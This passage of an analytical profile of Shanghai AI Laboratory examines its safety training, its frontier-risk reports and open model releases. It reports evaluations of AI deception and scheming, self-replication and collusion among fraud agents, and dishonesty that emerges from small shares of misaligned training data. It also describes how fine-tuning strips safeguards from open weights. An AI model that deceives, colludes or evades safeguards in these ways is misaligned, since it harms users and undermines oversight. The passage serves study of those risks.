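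The experiment can still show whether a model got better or worse on a test after training, since that doesn't depend on how the axis is drawn. SafeWork-R1 improved on most of the tests of both kinds, which is good evidence against the view that safety training must always make a model less capable. This result matters because other researchers had reported a "safety tax" on reasoning models.

The cause of the improvement in capability is harder to identify. The training included general reasoning practice and examples from stronger models, either of which could have raised the general scores without any safety training. A better test would be to train a second copy of Qwen in the same way but without the safety and value data. If that copy ended up much more capable than SafeWork-R1, it would mean that safety training had reduced capability and that the comparison with the untouched base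 model had hidden the loss.

### The risk framework and its first use

SafeWork-R1's safety scores, like the laboratory's early benchmarks, mostly measure how a model answers questions. The risk framework also covers AI agents and deception. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

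The framework evaluates each danger by where someone might deploy the model, who or what the threat is, and which abilities the harm would require. It then turns the red and yellow lines of the AI-45° paper into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

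The report covers seven areas, and no model reached the red zone in any area that received a rating:

- In cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, all the models were green.
- In self-replication, and in deception and scheming, most were green but some reasoning models were yellow.
- In persuasion and manipulation, most were yellow.
- In biological and chemical risks, which Concordia AI evaluated, the authors could not rule out that most were yellow.
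- For collusion between AI agents, the authors set no threshold, because the danger depends on the surrounding society as well as on the model.

The cyber results show how much these ratings depend on where the authors drew the lines. On a set of 40 security challenges, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 25%, against a yellow line of 40%. In a more realistic test of autonomous attacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7%, against a yellow line of 50%, and no model completed the longest attack. The authors proposed both thresholds from these same results, so the fact that every model fell short of them isn't very informative. In the detailed cyber section, they add that frontier models may have crossed the yellow lines anyway, a caveat missing from the summary. They set no numerical red line there, leaving that judgement to experts and more realistic tests.

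In the collusion experiment, 10 malicious AI agents tried to defraud 100 others on a simulated social network. With DeepSeek-R1 controlling the fraudsters, 41% of the targets lost money, but only 17% did when the fraudsters could not cooperate. This shows that testing models one at a time can miss a danger. The rates don't apply to people, because a single Alibaba model controlled all the targets.

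Shanghai AI Lab also found that newer models scored lower on safety in tests of cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion, and took this as a sign that capability may be outpacing safety. That would support Zhou's diagnosis, but some of the decline follows from how the lab defined safety. In the cyber tests, the safety score is one minus the success rate, so a model's score falls as it gets better at the challenges, and a model that fails because it lacks the skill scores the same as one that refuses.

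The chemical score has a similar flaw. It averages five numbers: one minus the model's accuracy on each of three knowledge tests, and its rate of refusing harmful requests on two others. The yellow line is at 51.3%, and lower scores are worse. Consider a model that answers every knowledge question correctly and refuses every harmful request. It scores

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 40%,

which puts it in the yellow zone. A model that gets every question wrong and refuses nothing scores 60% and counts as green. There is a reason to include knowledge, since safeguards can fail and the knowledge would still be there. But a single average can't separate what a model knows from how well its developer has protected it.

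The laboratory therefore used two definitions of safety in the same month. For SafeWork-R1, safety meant behaving well, which can improve as a model becomes more capable. In the cyber tests it meant lacking a dangerous ability, so getting better at the task would make a model less safe rather than move it up the 45° line.

### The 2026 update

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues, including Zhou, updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* to version 1.5. They listed 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several from Chinese companies. The update covers cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It has no new experiments on biological and chemical risks or on collusion, and its summary table no longer assigns zones.

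The team expanded the test of autonomous cyberattacks to 32 environments and changed the scoring weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Both scores are lower than the best in 2025, but the test had become harder, so they don't show that models had become less dangerous. According to the text, no model got past up-to-date defences, but in the results table three models did so in one of three cases. If the text is right, Claude's total should be about 0.27.

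The experiments on deception are more worrying, because models could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of their training examples were misaligned. So few examples would be hard to guard against, since developers now train models on more data than anyone can check in full. Liu and colleagues also studied agents that build up their own memories and tools, and found that reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

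The team's main advance on the 2025 report was to test remedies. One training method cut the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36% without harming its general abilities. For cybersecurity, the team had one AI agent attack a system while another repaired it, and checked that each repair left the service working. Remedies are closer to what Zhou had asked for than measurement alone, because developers can use them when a model reaches a yellow line.

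### Whether the framework has constrained anyone

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out criteria for grading such frameworks. The criteria go beyond benchmark scores and include open-ended red-teaming before deployment, by both internal and external testers, with an explanation of why the testers had enough time, access and expertise. Any new dangers they find should lead to further risk modelling. The laboratory's 2025 report relied mainly on prepared tests, some of them tightly limited. In the security challenges, for example, each model had one run of at most 30 messages. The laboratory acknowledged that a determined attacker might get more out of the models, so its results could understate the risk.

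Tsinghua's entry for the 2025 report, which it credits to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), says international AI safety institutions have adopted the work, but doesn't name any or explain what adoption involved.

Neither risk report tested one of the laboratory's own models, and neither links a result to a decision to release or withhold a model. The 18 models in the first report came from other developers and were already available when the team chose them, so the laboratory could not apply its own rules to them. The report mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI had acted on assessments of their own systems. Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had classed its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The laboratory could have done the same with its own InternVL3-78B, which it was using for SafeWork-R1 that same month.

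## Open models, science and standards in practice

Under Zhou, the laboratory has kept releasing its own models with weights that anyone can download, but it left those models out of both risk reports.

### The models since 2024

The first releases after Zhou's arrival continued existing series. InternLM2.5 came out in July 2024, the month of his WAIC speeches, and the 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 followed in January 2025. In July 2025, the laboratory turned its main model series to science with Intern-S1.

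| Model | Release | Parameters | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | 241 billion | Scientific reasoning with text and images |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 4 February 2026 | 1 trillion | The same, on a larger scale |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 15 May 2026 | 35 billion | Specialist tasks in chemistry, biology and materials |
| Atria Dawn Preview | By September 2026 | 744 billion | Agents for research and engineering |
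| Sage-A1.5 | October 2026 | 36 billion | Agents for scientific exploration |
| Sage S2.1 Flash | November 2026 | 320 billion | Scientific data, software and office work |
| Sage-Interaction | 25 November 2026 | 9 billion | Live conversation by voice and video |

The series has a new English name, Sage, but its Chinese name is still 书生 ("scholar"). *Intern Large Models*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also lists a 753-billion-parameter model called Sage-S2.1. The largest model, Intern-S1-Pro, has 512 "experts" but uses only eight at a time, or about 22 billion parameters, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

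The laboratory built some of these models on other developers' open models. It based Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3 (InternLM, *Intern-S1* model card) and Intern-S2-Preview on Qwen3.5. Atria Dawn Preview started from GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.AI (赵, 2026, *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*), and Sage-Interaction from MiniCPM-o 4.5, another open Chinese model (杨, 2026, *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction*). This suits general-specialist integration, since the laboratory can take a good general model and add expertise. But Alibaba and Z.AI deserve some of the credit for the results, and the approach depends on such companies continuing to publish their models' weights.

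Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the models and use them commercially. However, *Intern-S1*, an independent assessment of openness by the European Open Source AI Index, found no information about the sources of Intern-S1-Pro's training data, so outsiders can't check what the model was trained on.

Sage S2.1 Flash, one of the laboratory's newest models, has separate encoders for molecules, proteins, DNA and RNA, and it can operate scientific software and check the results on screen. The laboratory compared it with five other models on 33 tests of general work. It came first on four, second on seven, and third or lower on the other 22. Its best-known win was in machine-learning engineering, where it scored 90.3 against 89.2 for the runner-up, according to 机器之心's *让AI成为自主进化的科学家！书生-S2.1 Flash登顶机器学习工程基准* (2026), a promotional announcement.

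Zhou told 范 and 江 in July 2026 that open and closed models each have their value, and that companies should choose between them according to their business model. He treats openness as a commercial choice rather than a principle. His answer leaves out safety, although the choice determines which safety measures a developer can still use after release.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model, because other people have their own copies. Those people can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. Few people have the computers and skill to do this with the largest models, but one capable team can publish an unsafe version for everyone else.

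Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out what developers can do instead. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI as a companion to version 2.0 of the one it had developed with the laboratory, which came out in July 2026. In version 2.0, the measures for yellow-zone models include checking who the users are, filtering what goes in and out, and overseeing where the model runs. Tse and colleagues point out that all of these depend on control that an open release gives away. They propose measures for each stage:

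- **Before training,** developers should remove hazardous material from the data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. This is among the most durable defences, though a user can still supply the missing information later.
- **Before release,** they should try to strip out the model's safeguards themselves and assess the most dangerous version they can produce. An open model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.
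- **At release,** only green-zone models should go straight to full publication. Yellow-zone models need staged or restricted access, and developers should hold back red-zone ones.
- **After release,** developers and hosting sites should track modified versions as well as they can.

The emphasis on early measures makes sense because later ones are fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. They also describe a staged release, in which Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

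The laboratory has shown little public sign of taking similar steps. The abstract and introduction of the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describe tests of coding, research and computer use, but do not mention safety tests, a risk zone or a staged release. The announcement linked directly to the weights. The laboratory may have assessed the model privately, but if so, it is not giving users the information its partner's framework recommends publishing.

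Such an assessment would be useful for Sage S2.1 Flash. The model's technical report gives "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, as a longer-term goal. Supervised research of this kind doesn't break the scientists' agreement of March 2024, which ruled out self-improvement without human approval. But after an open release, the laboratory cannot know whether anyone is supervising the research. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That assumption is weaker for a model whose makers advertise its skill at AI research.

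Filtering training data is also harder for a laboratory that specialises in science. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Intern-S1 on more than 2.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of scientific data, according to the technical report *Intern-S1* (2025). A strict filter may remove some of the biology and chemistry that makes such a model useful.

The case for openness is still strong. The laboratory could train SafeWork-R1 only because Alibaba had published the weights of the underlying model, and much research on the inner workings of models needs the same access. A model that does little more than Qwen or GLM, which people can already download, adds little risk, and Sage S2.1 Flash had only about 1,900 recorded downloads on Hugging Face in late November. The laboratory should concentrate its testing on the scientific skills it has added, because that is where its models are most likely to go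 beyond what was already available.

### Research as "the next coding"

Zhou concentrates on science because he thinks it will make AI more intelligent as well as help scientists. The laboratory calls this programme AGI4S, or AGI for Science, and dates the idea to 2024. He explained it in a September 2026 speech, published by 上海科技 as *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (2026). In his view, "AI for science" treats AI as a tool that specialists bring to scientists. In AGI4S, AI is also supposed to widen the range of ideas that scientists can explore, while experiments give AI better training and a harder test. He said AGI4S doesn't require AGI to exist first, despite the name.

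Zhou uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as his example of what AGI4S should go beyond. He told Huang that AlphaFold succeeded because the problem had a clear goal, plenty of data and a huge number of possible answers to search. He thinks there has been no second AlphaFold because few scientific problems have all three.

Zhou's slogan for the next step is that research is "the next coding". AI might improve at research as it has at coding if it could get the kind of feedback from experiments that it already gets from running programs. He concedes that the comparison is limited because scientists seldom publish their failures and even expert feedback can be wrong. For example, one conference may reject a paper that the next names the best of the year. He expects AI to need two or three more jumps in ability before it can properly help with frontier research.

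The 3% success rate that he cites for end-to-end research comes from a benchmark by the Allen Institute, according to 谢 (2026) in *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲*. An end-to-end test is severe because one failure can spoil the whole project. If a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes all ten only

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

of the time. A figure of 3% is therefore compatible with a model that is quite good at most parts of research. The same arithmetic means that the figure could rise quickly, since a model that is right 90% of the time at each step would finish about 35% of projects. Zhou also cited a test that the laboratory had built with 100 scientists in ten fields, on which most of the best models scored below 50. In another, NatureBench, the best model could not reproduce the findings of a *Nature*-level paper even with the references and data.

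AI's record in mathematics looks different. In the September speech, Zhou said that 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving existence and smoothness for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In October, Intern-S2 helped to prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, and the proof passed a formal check, according to Leiphone's *上海AI实验室“书生-S2”大模型进入前沿数学研究流程* (2026).

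A proof shows that AI can solve at least one very hard problem that people have already stated exactly, if it has unlimited attempts. The benchmark's 3% figure measures how often a model completes a whole project, including parts where it gets no immediate feedback on whether it is right. Both results fit Zhou's emphasis on quick feedback, because a computer can check a formal proof much as it can check a program. They fit less well with his description of science as the "cold" area of AI, because mathematics was no longer cold by September.

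Zhou also compared the 88 hours with the nearly 200 years that people had spent on the equations, and concluded that AI saves the most time on the oldest problems. The comparison is unfair to the mathematicians, because they did not work on the problem continuously and the agents started with everything the mathematicians had learned. Zhou did acknowledge that people had defined the problem and done the preparatory work.

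### The Duanyan platform

The laboratory launched Duanyan (书生·端砚), a platform named after a prized type of inkstone, on 17 July 2026 to try to provide the missing feedback. It succeeded a platform from the year before. 董 and 孙 (2026) reported in *上海人工智能实验室发布新一代科学发现平台* that Duanyan connects scientific models with analysis software, laboratory data and robots. To modify a protein, for example, a researcher sets a goal, several models propose designs, and the platform screens them by computer. Robots then make and test the best ones, and the results go into the next round of designs. A separate AI agent checks the references, calculations and outputs for errors.

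The platform's best-known result is in protein engineering. According to 谢, Zhang Shuyi's group at Tsinghua used it to search for useful combinations of mutations, and after two rounds found one that performed 77% better than the best result previously published in *Nature* and 50 times better than the natural protein. If both comparisons use the same measure, the earlier record was already about 28 times better than the natural protein (50 / 1.77), so much of the improvement came before Duanyan. A 77% gain in two rounds is still impressive. The key mutations were in a part of the protein that researchers had thought unimportant, so the models may have found mutations that experts would have overlooked.

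The result can't show how much the platform contributed. Xie doesn't name the protein or the function that improved, and gives no comparison with a similar team using ordinary methods. The result is also a single success that the laboratory selected for a launch.

A second example is harder to accept as stated. In September Zhou said that work with Wuhan University on making chemicals with electricity had cut development time from 5–10 years to 1–2. The problem suits automation because there are nearly two million possible combinations of conditions. But Duanyan was then two months old and its predecessor 14 months old, so the shorter time must be partly a forecast or include earlier work.

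### Committees of young researchers

Zhou says he has also changed how the laboratory makes decisions. In the July interview with 范 and 江, he said academic committees led by young researchers are replacing the usual hierarchy of institute heads and department directors. Young researchers in each field choose the members. The committees set research directions, allocate resources and judge results, and they are supposed to ignore titles and ask whether the work solves a real problem.

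The laboratory also has a centre for exploratory work, where young researchers can propose risky ideas without a long application. If the centre accepts an idea, they get computing power and staff to pursue it alongside their main work. The project may become one of the laboratory's main programmes or lead to a product. Zhou also counts it as a success if the project shows that the idea doesn't work. He said one doctoral student whose idea was accepted now leads a larger team than some senior researchers do.

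This may turn out to be one of his more important changes, because a director can control how a laboratory is organised more directly than what its research produces. He clearly thinks organisation matters, and argued in September that Thomas Edison's great achievement was the Menlo Park laboratory, where specialists worked together systematically, and that the light bulb was a by-product. So far the only account of the committees is Zhou's own, and it is unclear from it whether they can overrule him or how much of the budget they control.

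### National standards for AI security

Zhou's influence now extends beyond the laboratory. Between 31 March and 3 April 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set up Working Group 9 (WG9) on AI security with Zhou as chair. It had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards. (The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so English sources use either for the group's subject.)

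WG9 has grown quickly. At its first meeting it discussed eight new proposals and five standards already in development. When it met again in Shanghai on 12–13 May, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended, and the agenda listed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

Two of the projects from the first meeting are for mandatory standards. The first covers AI services that imitate human companions, and WG9's leaders expect approval in April 2027. The second covers AI agents that operate phones, computers or cloud services. It would require activity logs, a means of emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is still unclear and that binding rules could come too early.

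The first mandatory projects deal mainly with consumer products. The chairmanship may still become what TIME describes, a central role in deciding how to measure frontier risks before they become crises. Zhou shares control of the projects, since the internet regulator proposed the agent standard and China Mobile is leading the drafting. The requirements for shutdown and human intervention are still relevant to AI that escapes control, and a mandatory standard would bind companies, which the laboratory's own framework cannot do.

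### How outsiders judge the laboratory

Most outside assessments of the laboratory are favourable, but they are less independent than they look. MERICS recommends that Europeans work with the laboratory and says it has deeper technical expertise than the European Commission's AI Office. However, MERICS relies on Concordia AI for the claim that the laboratory leads technical safety research, and Concordia AI later became the laboratory's partner on the risk framework. MERICS also reported that the laboratory was leading standards work on large language models long before WG9 existed, so Zhou's chairmanship of WG9 builds on an established position.

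TIME's profile is short and quotes only Zhou. He says China and the United States don't need identical rules if they share testing methods and report incidents promptly. This is realistic because countries can compare test results without agreeing on what to ban.

The most critical of these assessments is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It studies the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes the laboratory and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association's leaders launched it in Paris in February 2025. The paper finds that the association mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Some members, including the laboratory, do test models, but the paper describes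 the quality and nature of their evaluations as "sometimes unclear".

The laboratory answered part of that criticism a month later, when it published its first risk report with detailed methods and thresholds. But outsiders still know little about how it evaluates its own models.

Singer and colleagues also argue that Beijing's immediate priority is innovation for economic growth, and that it probably supports the association more to take part in international discussions than out of deep concern about safety. Zhou's work fits that priority. He told TIME that safety is "not a brake on AI innovation" but part of what lets it reach the real world. The mandatory standards are some evidence that Beijing has since become more willing to impose limits, though it has started with companion services and agents rather than the catastrophic risks in the laboratory's framework.
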